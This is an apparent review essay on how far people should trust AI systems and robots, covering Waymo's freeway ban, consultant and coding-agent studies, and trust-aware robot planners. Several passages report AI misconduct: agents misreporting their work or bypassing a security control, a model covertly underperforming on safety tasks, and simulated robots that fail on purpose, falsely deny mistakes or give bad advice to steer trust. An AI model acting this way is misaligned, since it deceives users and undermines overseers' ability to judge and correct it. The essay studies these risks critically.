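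Generalisation between tasks could explain part of this gap. A driver may watch her car follow a lane for thousands of miles before it meets a fire engine parked across that lane. To her, both are ordinary driving, and any person who could do the first could do the second. If the car's skills at the two are only weakly related, those miles could make her too sure that it will stop, just as watching a robot lift ten mugs made its owner too sure about wine glasses. This explanation is plausible, but neither the surveys nor the investigation tested it. To do so, researchers would have to ask drivers how likely the car is to stop for a parked vehicle, and see whether the answer rises as they drive more miles without meeting one.

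### A car with permission for some roads and not others

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, said in September 2026 that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). That implies about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers. The gap was wider for crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists, according to Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026).

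An independent study by IIHS also found a large advantage. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). However, data on autonomous cars are much harder to sort through than data on crashes by human drivers, as Hughes (2026) notes in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*. The advantage may also vary by city, since Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception.

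On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Another had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The DMV had already restricted Waymo once, after similar incidents in May, and the company had taken steps to fix the problem. The DMV called the repeated incursions an imminent hazard to public safety.

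The crash record and the ban are compatible, because an overall rate is weak evidence about rare conditions. Suppose one mile in every thousand runs through a freeway work zone, and the cars' injury crash rate there is ten times that of human drivers. Over 271 million miles, the cars would have about ten injury crashes in work zones, compared with one for human drivers. If the cars had matched human drivers in work zones, the overall reduction would be 83% instead of 82%. The injury figures also leave out any car that drives into a closure without hurting anyone.

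A self-driving car's operational design domain is the set of roads and conditions in which it may drive itself. Permission to operate within such a domain works like trust granted task by task. Waymo's cars may still carry passengers on city streets. They may not drive on California freeways with nobody at the wheel, but tests there with trained specialists on board will continue, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). In Lee and See's terms, the permission has high functional specificity and some temporal specificity, because the restriction lasts until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

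After the incidents, Waymo paused freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them, including Phoenix and Miami, but kept its city services running (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). In effect, it treated a failure on one freeway as strong evidence about other freeways and weak evidence about city streets. Extending the failure to other freeways is sensible if the cars run the same software everywhere. Discounting it for city streets is less certain to be right because cities have roadworks too, though a car can stop more safely at 25 miles an hour than at 65.

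Closing every freeway is a broad response to failures in work zones, but the rule works because the car can tell in advance which roads are freeways. A narrower rule, such as "stay out of construction closures", would depend on the ability that failed. Passengers who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway may now travel with a human driver, who may be more likely to crash. The crash totals can't show whether the ban makes these passengers safer, because they combine all kinds of road.

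Neither arrangement requires passengers' trust to be accurate. A Waymo passenger can't choose to ride through a work zone on Route 101, whatever she believes about the car, whereas the driver of a partially automated car has to judge from moment to moment whether the system can handle what is ahead. The drawback of Waymo's arrangement is that the regulator can also be wrong. The cars that entered the closure had permission to be on that freeway.

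### Consultants with a task that GPT-4 got wrong

The best-known evidence about AI's uneven capability at work comes from an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues described it in a 2023 working paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, which *Organization Science* later published. Each consultant had no AI, access to GPT-4, or access to GPT-4 plus a short introduction to writing prompts. The model was the version available in spring 2023, so the results don't show what current models can do.

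About half the consultants did 18 small tasks to develop a new shoe, from brainstorming ideas to writing a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks than those without it, worked 25% faster, and produced work that graders rated about 40% higher in quality.

The other half used a spreadsheet of financial figures and notes from staff interviews to advise a company's chief executive on which of its brands had the most potential. Details in the notes changed what the figures meant, though the figures seemed to settle the question on their own. About 84% of consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 70% of those with GPT-4 alone and 60% of those who had also received the introduction. Taken together, the two groups with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than the group without it.

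Both are ordinary consulting tasks, and nothing about the second suggests that an AI will do badly at it. A consultant with an 84% chance of getting the second right alone should have followed GPT-4 only when it was more likely than that to be right. Many evidently followed it when it was wrong, perhaps partly because its writing sounded convincing. Graders gave higher marks to the AI users' written recommendations, including those that reached the wrong answer.

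With about 125 people in each group, a ten-point gap could be chance, so the lower score after the introduction is only weak evidence that training made people too confident.

This experiment doesn't quite show that people cannot tell what AI is good at, though it is often cited as proof. The researchers deliberately built the second task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong, so the 19-point loss doesn't measure how often consultants meet such tasks in their work. The main results also concern performance, not what consultants expected of GPT-4. And because different people did the two kinds of task, the consultants who went wrong on the brands had not just watched GPT-4 succeed with the shoes, so trust transferred from that task can't explain why they followed its advice.

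### How programmers supervise a coding agent

Consultants in the experiment had one session with the AI, but people who program with AI agents often use them every day, and the companies that make the agents can see how users' supervision changes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed the use of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code. By default, the user has to approve each action before the agent takes it, but she can switch on automatic approval. She can also interrupt the agent at any time.

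New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users supervise in a different way, though a record of approvals alone would have made them seem to be getting careless. Someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one before it happens, so she rarely needs to interrupt, whereas someone who lets the agent run has to watch it and step in when something goes wrong.

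This is reasonable, but the figures have other explanations. Anthropic notes that new users may not have changed the default settings yet, and that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. The mix of users may also change, because people who dislike the agent are less likely to reach 750 sessions. Suppose 20 of 100 newcomers always use automatic approval and the other 80 never do. If all 20 keep using the agent but 50 of the 80 give up, the share of sessions with automatic approval will rise from 20% to 40%, though nobody has changed how they work. Following the same people over time would rule this out.

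The interruptions also don't show that users step in at the right moments. Anthropic had Claude classify a large sample of interruptions by reason. In 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, users already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. To tell whether users' supervision tracks the agent's reliability at all, researchers would also need to know how often the agent went wrong and nobody interrupted.

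Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Reliance seems to have grown with reliability, as it would if trust were calibrated. But Claude itself judged which sessions had succeeded, and the staff of an AI company may learn about a new model's strengths faster than other people.

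Anthropic argues that people still give the agent less autonomy than it could handle. For comparison, it cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The agent's median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only 0.1% of turns lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that these figures are not directly comparable, because METR's estimate is based on how long a person would need, while turn length measures how long the agent ran.

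Another reason not to infer under-trust from this gap is that a 50% success rate is enough only for someone whose delegation threshold is below 50%. A programmer who needs to be 90% sure of success will give the agent much shorter tasks, and she may be right to do so even if she knows exactly what it can do.

On Anthropic's wider service, which businesses use to build their own agents, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, even though more can go wrong in complex work. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come from more experienced users. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

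Low stakes may also justify heavy reliance here. Claude classified only 0.8% of the actions on this service as irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). Nearly half of the actions involved software engineering, where people can run the code to see whether it works. Anthropic considers it an open question whether other fields will adopt agents in the same way. In law or medicine, for example, checking an agent's work may take a lot of effort, so trust could grow more slowly.

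### Failures that users do not notice

Programmers learn from an agent's failures only if they notice them. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, studied cases in which agents carried out a task in a way the user had not wanted or expected, excluding cases where the agent wasn't capable enough. They identified 6,623 reports of such failures in 163,487 Reddit posts and sorted them into 23 kinds. The most common were continuing without making progress (15%), ignoring an explicit instruction (13%) and departing from the expected workflow (12%).

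Another 10% of the reports described agents that gave a false account of what they had done. In one report, an agent claimed to have updated 15 files, but the user later found that it had missed one of them. A user who relies on the agent's own summaries to judge it will count that job as a success and raise her trust when she should lower it.

The researchers then surveyed 73 people who used agents often. Each read descriptions of five of the 23 kinds of failure and rated from 1 to 5 how serious each was, how easy it would be to notice, and how willing they would be to delegate again. Failures that people considered more serious, such as an agent bypassing a security control to finish its work, tended to be ones they expected to be harder to notice (the correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61 across the 23 kinds).

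People who had experienced a failure considered it less serious and easier to notice than people who only thought it could happen, and they were 0.87 points more willing to delegate again. Mittal and colleagues compare this to a finding from risk research that people give more weight to a danger they have read about than to one they have experienced. The survey also suggests that experienced users had found practical remedies, such as clearer instructions or more checking. One participant showed a fairly specific form of distrust, continuing to use the agent to write code but making a habit of reviewing the changes instead of trusting the agent's summary of them.

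Selection could produce the same results. The researchers recruited frequent users, so the survey probably missed people who gave up on agents after a failure. People who delegate a lot will also have met more kinds of failure, so experience of failure would correlate with willingness to delegate even if failures never made anyone more willing. And people can't report failures they didn't notice. Only one of the 14 people asked about leaks of private information reported one, which could mean that leaks are rare or that people don't find out about them.

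Users' memories are also a poor guide to an agent's record. Before seeing the descriptions, participants had to recall a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of the sort the researchers meant, and together they mentioned only 14 of the 23 kinds of failure. How often people recalled a kind of failure was unrelated to how many recognised it later. For example, 13 of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it earlier. People's ratings of their trust in an agent presumably rest on the few failures that come to mind.

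### How reliability varies between tasks

Even a user with a perfect memory would need to keep a separate record for each kind of task. Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026) that developers should measure and describe how unevenly their models perform.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents used by the company's own researchers succeed without human help. Between August and mid-October 2026, the agents did so in an estimated 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of tasks writing code to run models and serve them to users, as EconoTimes reports in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). As with the household robot, no single level of trust could be accurate for both kinds of task.

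The agents' estimated success rate also changed quickly. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, it rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. A researcher who formed an accurate view in March and didn't revise it would have been far too pessimistic by October. However, OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they gave the agents, so the rise may not be due to improvement alone.

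The comparison between tasks calls for the same caution, because the rates describe only the jobs that researchers chose to hand over, which may not be typical. If the researchers kept the hardest serving code for themselves, the agents' success rate on all such code would be lower than 25%. OpenAI's researchers also know these agents unusually well, and someone with less experience might choose worse jobs and give worse instructions. Some of the other 75% of attempts may still have been useful, since an attempt that needed one correction from a person would not count as an unaided success.

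Tasks can also differ in ways unrelated to difficulty. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that one of its models completed about 10% of the work in coding tasks with one stated purpose and about 16% in matched tasks with another.

Delegating work to an agent that succeeds only a quarter of the time can be a good decision for researchers. Suppose a success saves a programmer three hours, and a failure that she spots immediately wastes 20 minutes. Her delegation threshold is then 10%, and at a success rate of 25% she saves an average of 30 minutes per task. An observer who saw her repeatedly delegate to an agent that usually fails might conclude that she trusted it too much, even if she knew its success rate exactly.

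Now suppose she doesn't spot the failures immediately, and each one takes her two hours to repair later. Her threshold rises to 40%, and she loses an average of 45 minutes every time she delegates. Her trust in the agent is just as accurate as before. To tell whether she relies on it too much, a researcher would need to know how likely she thinks it is to succeed, how often it does succeed on that kind of task, and how soon she finds out when it fails. Usage logs can record her approvals and interruptions, but they don't contain her estimate of the agent's chances, and they capture the other two only in part.

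## Robots that estimate a person's trust and act on it

A robot with a model of someone's trust can use it to choose what to do next. It might begin with a task the person is likely to let it finish, or explain a failure in the way most likely to keep them using it. In *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics*, Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 101 papers that tested mathematical models of trust. They note that such models have seldom influenced how a robot behaves, although researchers have recently begun to use them this way.

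### Planning when trust is hidden

In *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018), a robot and a person clear three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass off a table. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person either lets it continue or moves the object herself.

The team earns 1 point if the robot moves a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. The team loses nothing if the robot drops a bottle, but loses 4 points for the can and 9 for the glass. If the person steps in, the score doesn't change. Her delegation threshold is therefore 75% for the glass, 67% for the can and zero for a bottle. The robot always succeeded in the experiments, so the team missed out on points every time someone stepped in. Participants didn't know that the robot would always succeed.

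To choose the order of the objects, Chen and colleagues used a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. This is a way to plan a series of actions when part of the situation is hidden. It has these parts:

- The state is everything that affects what happens next. Here it consists of the objects left on the table, which the robot can see, and the person's trust on a scale from 1 to 7, which it can't.
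- The robot's actions are the objects it can reach for.
- The observations are what the robot can see after it acts, mainly whether the person steps in.
- The transition rules give the probability of each next state. For example, trust tends to rise after a success, and to stay the same or fall slightly after the person steps in.
- The reward is the number of points.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and what the robot and person do. The trust level therefore has to summarize everything the person has seen the robot do.

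The researchers used data from 76 people, who did the task online and rated their trust after each object, to estimate how trust changes and how it affects people's choices. In their model, a person lets the robot continue with probability S(qg − (1 − q)l), where q is how likely she thinks the robot is to succeed, g is the number of points the team gains if the robot succeeds, and l is the number the team loses if it fails. S is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and equals 50% at zero.

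Suppose the robot's software assigns a 50% probability to each of two levels of trust. At the high level, a person thinks the robot has a 90% chance of moving any object safely, and at the low level, a 60% chance. When the robot reaches for the glass, she has a 14% chance of stepping in if her trust is high and an 86% chance if it is low. If she steps in, the software should raise its probability of low trust from 50% to 86%. If she steps in when the robot reaches for a bottle, that probability should rise only to 55%, because people step in for bottles about as often whether their trust is high or low.

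The planner repeats this kind of calculation for every object and for the choices that might follow, then picks the action that earns the most points on average over the rest of the task. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) applies the same approach to a robot's movements and uses the person's takeovers as evidence of her trust.

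### Bottles before the wine glass

Chen and colleagues compared this planner with one that ignored changes in trust. The robot using the other planner picked up the most valuable objects first, starting with the glass. The trust-aware robot started with the bottles and left the glass until its estimate of the person's trust was high enough.

In an online experiment with 201 people, those who worked with the trust-aware robot stepped in 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass. In a second experiment, 20 people worked with a real robot. When the robot was trust-aware, nobody stepped in for the can, and people stepped in 71% less often for the glass. Teams with the trust-aware robot scored significantly more points in both experiments.

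These results show that the order mattered, but not that the robot needed to estimate trust. A robot that always moved the bottles first might have done just as well, but the researchers didn't test one. The two groups' average trust didn't differ significantly as the task went on. Chen and colleagues suggest that early successes raise trust more than later ones, which may have offset the extra interventions in the group without the trust-aware robot. People may also have grown tired of intervening by the time the trust-aware robot reached for the glass.

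The evidence that trust drove people's choices was also modest. A model that included trust fitted the original 76 people's choices only slightly better than one without it (log-likelihoods of −153.4 and −156.4), and it had more adjustable parameters.

### When bottles are weak evidence about glasses

The planner uses one trust level for the whole robot, so a success with a bottle also raises its estimate of the person's trust with the glass. But Soh and colleagues concluded that trust transfers less readily from easy tasks to hard ones than from hard tasks to easy ones. If so, the person could still stop the robot from moving the glass even after it had moved every bottle perfectly.

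The earlier invented example shows how large this problem could be. In it, someone trusted a robot at 76% for an easy task and 24% for a hard one. If the easy task is moving a bottle and the hard one is moving the glass, three successes with bottles would raise her trust with the glass only to 34%, far below her 75% threshold. One success with the glass would raise it to 47%.

A planner with a separate trust level for each task might look for an object between a bottle and a glass, such as an unbreakable cup with a thin stem. Soh and colleagues suggest using their Gaussian-process and neural-network models in planners of this kind. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, starting with the bottles reduced interventions less for the glass than for the can, as we would expect if trust transferred only weakly from the bottles to the glass. But the glass was also the riskier object, which could explain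 the difference by itself.

*A Unified Bi-directional Model for Natural and Artificial Trust in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Azevedo-Sa, Yang and colleagues, 2021) includes task difficulty in another way. In its model, each task requires a minimum level of certain capabilities, and trust is the probability that the robot has enough of each. Success at a demanding task is therefore strong evidence that the robot can do easier ones, but success at an easy task is only weak evidence that it can do demanding ones.

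They tested the model online with 284 people, who first rated how much sensing and processing power a self-driving car would need for four tasks. Participants then watched videos of a car attempting three of the tasks and rated their trust in it to do the fourth. The model's predictions were off by an average of 0.196 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.220 for Soh and colleagues' Gaussian process and 0.280 for a single-number model similar to OPTIMo. But the new model used more information than the Gaussian process, because it included people's own ratings of what each task required, while the Gaussian process used only written descriptions of the tasks.

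The same model can also estimate how far a robot should trust a person. Suppose the person has managed a task that requires a steadiness of 0.4 but failed at one that requires 0.8. The model treats every level between these as equally likely to be her limit, so it gives her a 75% chance of managing a task that requires 0.5. A planner could then give each task to the robot or the person, whichever is more likely to succeed.

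This would fix a gap in the table-clearing task, where a person who steps in never breaks anything. If she drops one glass in five, her steadiness compared with the robot's matters as well as her trust in it. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues tested this half of the model only in simulation.

### Failing on purpose

Because Chen and colleagues' robot never failed, nobody could trust it too much, and more trust generally meant a better score. If a robot has a weakness, though, too much trust can lower the score. Suppose the robot breaks every glass it touches, but the person trusts it so much that she steps in only 30% of the time. When it reaches for the glass, the team loses 6.3 points on average.

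Now suppose the robot first drops a bottle on purpose, so the team loses the 1 point it would have earned. If this makes the person step in for the glass 60% of the time, the average loss on the glass falls to 3.6 points. The team ends up 1.7 points better off, so a planner that maximises points will drop the bottle, even though nobody programmed it to deceive anyone.

Chen and colleagues note that their planner could make the robot fail deliberately when someone trusts it too much. They tested this only in simulation, where the average score was −1.36, compared with −1.65 for a robot that maximised trust. The simulation doesn't show how real people would respond.

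Dropping a bottle on purpose helps partly because the robot can only reach for things and cannot warn the person that it breaks glasses. If it could warn her and she believed it, she would step in every time it reached for a glass, and the team would lose nothing. The deliberate drop also gives her false evidence about how well the robot handles bottles, which a warning would not.

### Denials, explanations and apologies

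Robots can also influence trust through what they tell people after a failure. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* describes an experiment in which people in a simulated hospital decided 60 times whether to let a robot deliver medicine by itself or steer it by remote control. The robot succeeded 75% of the time when it worked by itself, and it gave one of four kinds of message after each failure. The researchers used the choices of 16 participants to estimate how each kind of message affected trust, which their model treats as either high or low.

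| Message after a failure | Chance that high trust stays high | Chance that low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | 88% | 0% |
| Short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Apology and promise | 67% | 4% |

Of the messages, denial best prevented a loss of trust, and long explanations best restored it. But a successful delivery restored low trust 21% of the time, about twice as often as the best message.

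The differences between messages are uncertain. Even if participants had sent the robot out alone every time, there would have been only about 240 failures, or 60 for each message, split between people with high and low trust. The gap between denial and a short explanation could be due to one or two decisions. The robot also gave a message after every failure, so the experiment can't show whether any message worked better than silence.

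A bigger problem is that participants would have scored more by trusting the robot less. A successful delivery by the robot alone earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering it earned 30. Sending it alone therefore scored better on average than steering it only if it had at least an 87% chance of success. At 75%, sending it alone earned an average of 12.5 points, 17.5 fewer than steering it. Yet people with high trust sent it alone at least 91% of the time. Steering took effort that wasn't included in the score, but a message that kept trust high encouraged a bad decision by the measure participants were supposed to maximise.

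Some of the long explanations were also misleading. In one, the robot attributed the problem to a smudged camera and said it wouldn't happen again because someone had cleaned the lens, but the success rate stayed at 75%.

The researchers advise against using denial to hide a robot's mistakes but see nothing wrong with a truthful denial. If a delivery fails because nobody was there to receive it, the failure is poor evidence about the robot, and explaining this should make people's trust more accurate.

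An apology can restore trust even though it is usually little evidence that a robot will succeed next time. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, a four-legged robot failed at tasks modelled on construction work, then showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. This restored 44% of the lost trust when the task was delivering materials and 38% when it was gathering information. Most of the recovery came from ratings of the robot's interaction and communication, but ratings of its competence also partly recovered.

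### When misleading people improves the score

The main objection to these robots is that they can manipulate people by steering their trust. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, show how this could happen without anyone intending it. They simulated a robot that scans 15 sites for threats and advises a person at each site whether to put on heavy protective gear. The gear takes time to put on, but the person may get hurt without it.

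They considered that a person who distrusts the robot might ignore its advice and use her own judgment, or might do the opposite of what it recommends. If the robot's planner assumes the second, its best strategy when trust is low is to give bad advice. For example, when the robot detects a threat, it recommends going in without the gear, so she puts the gear on and stays safe. She then sees that the advice was wrong and trusts the robot even less, which makes her easier to steer this way at the next site.

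When trust started at 33% and the robot could detect threats accurately, this strategy lowered trust to 22% and produced an average mission score of −768 (scores closer to zero are better). Guo and colleagues then added a bonus for advice that turned out to be right, and reduced the bonus as the mission went on. With the bonus, trust ended at 35%, but the score was about 8% worse, at −833. When trust started at 67%, the bonus barely changed the score.

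Even with the bonus, the robot's best strategy could still be to give bad advice at the last site, where it had no future interactions to protect.

Manipulation also lowers the robot's score if the planner misjudges the person. When the simulated person started with low trust and used her own judgment, a robot that expected her to do the opposite of what it told her scored −809, while one that predicted her behaviour correctly scored −711. Guo and colleagues cite evidence that people sometimes do the opposite of what they are told. But the simulation had no human participants, so it shows what a planner might do if people behave this way and doesn't measure how often they do.

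Tricking people can have other downsides. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025), people enjoyed the robot more when it playfully deceived them during a handover than when it handed the item over directly, but they rated the deceptive robot as less reliable, ethical and transparent. These people noticed the deception. If a robot falsely denies a mistake and nobody finds out, its maker may face no consequences, so fear of losing people's trust won't always prevent deception.

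### Three goals for a planner

The tricks a planner will use depend on the goal its designers give it. The table compares three possible goals, assuming the planner pursues each one exactly as stated.

| Action | Highest trust | Best team performance | Accurate trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the bottles before the glass | Allowed | Allowed if it improves the score | Allowed if she trusts the robot too little |
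| Falsely deny a mistake | Allowed | Allowed if it improves the score | Allowed if she trusts the robot too little |
| Drop a bottle on purpose | Not allowed | Allowed if it improves the score | Allowed if she trusts the robot too much |
| Warn her that it breaks glasses | Not allowed | Allowed if it improves the score | Allowed if she trusts it too much with glasses |

Maximising trust is a poor goal because it would stop a robot from warning anyone about its weaknesses. Maximising team performance avoids this problem, but gives the robot no reason to prefer honest methods to dishonest ones.

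Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* that trust should match a robot's skills. But a robot could still lie to achieve this if only the final level of trust matters. Suppose a woman's trust in a robot is 60%, and the robot succeeds 80% of the time. If the robot falsely denies its last mistake, her trust might rise to exactly 80%. By Jacovi and Miller's standard, that trust would be unwarranted, because the same lie would have raised it just as much if the robot succeeded only 40% of the time.

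Designers who want to rule this out need to restrict the robot's methods as well as its goal. Mazzola and colleagues do this to some extent, because they want robots to earn trust by communicating their intentions and goals clearly. A stricter rule would forbid false statements and staged failures even when they improve the score.

Designers can reply that a robot can't avoid influencing trust. The robot that reached for the glass first also affected how people saw it, and they stopped it from doing something it could do well. Chen and colleagues also assume that the person and the robot want the same result. If they do, the planner builds trust only when that helps the person get what she wants.

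A good defence of moving the bottles first in their experiment is that the robot really could lift the glass, so the extra trust was deserved and the team benefited. But this defence depends on who sets the reward. Suppose a successful lift earns 3 points, and the manufacturer's planner deducts 1 point for a broken glass, while the owner would lose 9. If the robot succeeds half the time, the planner's expected gain is 1 point per attempt, so it will act to raise the owner's trust. The owner loses an average of 3 points each time she lets the robot try.

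A ban on false statements wouldn't solve this either. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone can change another person's decisions by choosing which true facts to reveal. The manufacturer's robot could move a dozen bottles without any deception and let the owner draw the wrong conclusion about glasses. The paper recommends judging systems by whether people delegate, check and intervene appropriately, not by whether users approve of them. It also says that a system shouldn't seek more autonomy at the expense of limits its user has chosen. For example, if an owner has told the robot never to touch glasses, it shouldn't keep trying to change her mind.

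### Showing people the situations that matter

Designers can also try to make trust more accurate by choosing more informative evidence. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018), Huang, Bhatia and colleagues propose showing people how a robot acts in "critical states", where its choice matters most. For example, a self-driving car has to slow down at once if the car in front of it brakes hard, whereas on an empty highway it can speed up or slow down slightly without much consequence.

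The researchers found these situations by using the robot's estimates of how well things will turn out after each possible action. A situation is critical if the estimate for the best action is much higher than the average across actions. The method works even if nobody can interpret the rest of the robot's software.

They tested it with 60 people and two simulated self-driving cars. One car crashed about once every 700 time steps and the other about once every 640, but the second failed in a few simple situations that the first could handle. For each car, participants saw ten critical situations, ten random ones or a minute of ordinary driving, then said how likely they would be to take control in new situations.

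Only people who had seen the critical situations were significantly more likely to take control from the worse car than from the better one. They also rated the worse car lower, but not significantly. In critical situations, they were less willing than the other groups to take control from either car. The method therefore seems to improve resolution, but the experiment doesn't show that it brought trust to the right level.

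The method has another weakness, because the robot's own estimates determine what people see. If a car hasn't learned that red lights matter, no red light will appear among its critical situations, and a passenger has to notice that one is missing. Huang and colleagues tested whether people notice such omissions in an earlier experiment, with 72 people judging software that played the video game Pong. Participants trusted the software much less when they saw it make a wrong move in a critical situation, but their trust did not fall significantly when one of the critical situations was missing.

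## Ways to correct trust and direct human checking

A remedy for over-reliance improves people's judgment only if it makes them better at telling an AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Simply lowering their trust can make them accept fewer mistakes, but they may also reject more good work. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 90 of them right, and a user accepts 80% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. If a warning lowers both rates to 40%, she accepts 4 wrong answers instead of 8, and a researcher could report that the warning halved over-reliance. But she also accepts only 36 right answers instead of 72.

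Doctors show the same trade-off. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists who trusted an AI more were more likely to follow its advice when it was right, but less likely to keep to their own judgment when the AI was wrong.

Raees and Papangelis counted seven studies in which attempts to correct trust made people's reliance more appropriate, five in which they made it less appropriate, and six in which they had no clear effect.

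### Making people think first

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested cognitive forcing functions, features that make people think about a problem instead of simply accepting the AI's answer. For example, a program might hide its advice until the user has committed to their own answer. These features reduced over-reliance significantly more than explanations of the AI's advice did. However, people tended to trust and like a system less when they performed better with it, and the benefit went mostly to people who enjoy effortful thinking.

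*Engaging with AI* (2025) suggests that extra thinking doesn't always help. Questions from the AI encouraged people to reflect but may have made their decisions less accurate, perhaps because of the added effort. Showing people the AI's confidence or a written explanation made their decisions more accurate.

### A reminder, highlighted words and a missing answer

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) measured how three remedies affected people's use of good and bad advice. They asked 400 people in the US to answer two difficult questions from the law-school admission test and to estimate, from photographs, the number of chickpeas in one jar and jellybeans in another. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. For the law-school questions, the researchers prepared right and wrong versions of the advice and picked one at random,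 so the advice was right about half the time.

One group saw the advice as the model wrote it. A second group saw the advice with a reminder at the end to verify the information. A third group saw red or pink highlighting on words the model had assigned a low probability. A fourth group saw the model's reasoning but had to work out the final answer from it. The table covers the law-school questions on which a participant's first answer differed from the advice.

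| Advice | Switched to it when it was right | Switched to it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Without the final answer | 58% | 37% |

With each of the three remedies, people followed wrong advice less often, but only the group with the reminder also followed right advice more often. In that group, the ratio of the rate of following right advice to the rate of following wrong advice rose from 1.17 to 1.62, the only significant improvement in this ratio (p = 0.04).

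That is weak evidence for reminders. The increase in following right advice was not significant by itself, each person answered only two of these questions, and the reminder did not significantly improve the ratio for the jars. The same reminder also appeared on every answer, so it gave no clue about which answers were wrong. It may have prompted people to read the argument more carefully. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that people who see the same warning every day may learn to ignore it.

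Whether a remedy helps also depends on how often the AI is right, so one that looks harmless with an unreliable AI could do harm with a better one. Suppose 100 people disagree with the AI, and it is right in 50 of these cases. At the rates in the table, 55 people would correctly choose whether to switch if they saw the unchanged advice, and 57 if they saw the highlighting. If the AI were right in 90 of the 100 cases and people responded in the same way, 64 would choose correctly with the unchanged advice, 53 with the highlighting, and about 70 with the reminder.

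For the jars, people who didn't see the final number had to do a small calculation to get it. The share who moved their estimate at all towards the advice fell from 91% to 67% when the advice was helpful and from 85% to 57% when it was unhelpful. Some people apparently ignored the advice to avoid doing the calculation.

Every group answered alone before seeing any advice, which itself prompts people to think first. The experiment therefore measured what the three remedies add to that step. People who go straight to a chatbot may respond differently to the remedies.

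### Showing where an AI is unsure

Unlike a reminder, which is the same for every answer, a display of the AI's uncertainty can vary between answers and between parts of an answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested how detailed such a display should be. They had 192 people who had degrees but did not work in medicine each answer eight difficult medical questions with help from a small GPT-4o model. The model was right on four questions and wrong on four. Participants could follow links in its answers or search the web before deciding.

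One group saw no uncertainty figures. Another saw one figure for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a figure for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth saw uncertain words shaded in red.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% |
| The whole answer | 77% | 55% |
| Each step | 82% | 52% |
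| Each word | 89% | 57% |

None of the displays made people's answers more accurate. People got 66% right without a display and between 62% and 65% with one. The word-by-word display raised overall agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, with no sign that it did so only when the AI was right.

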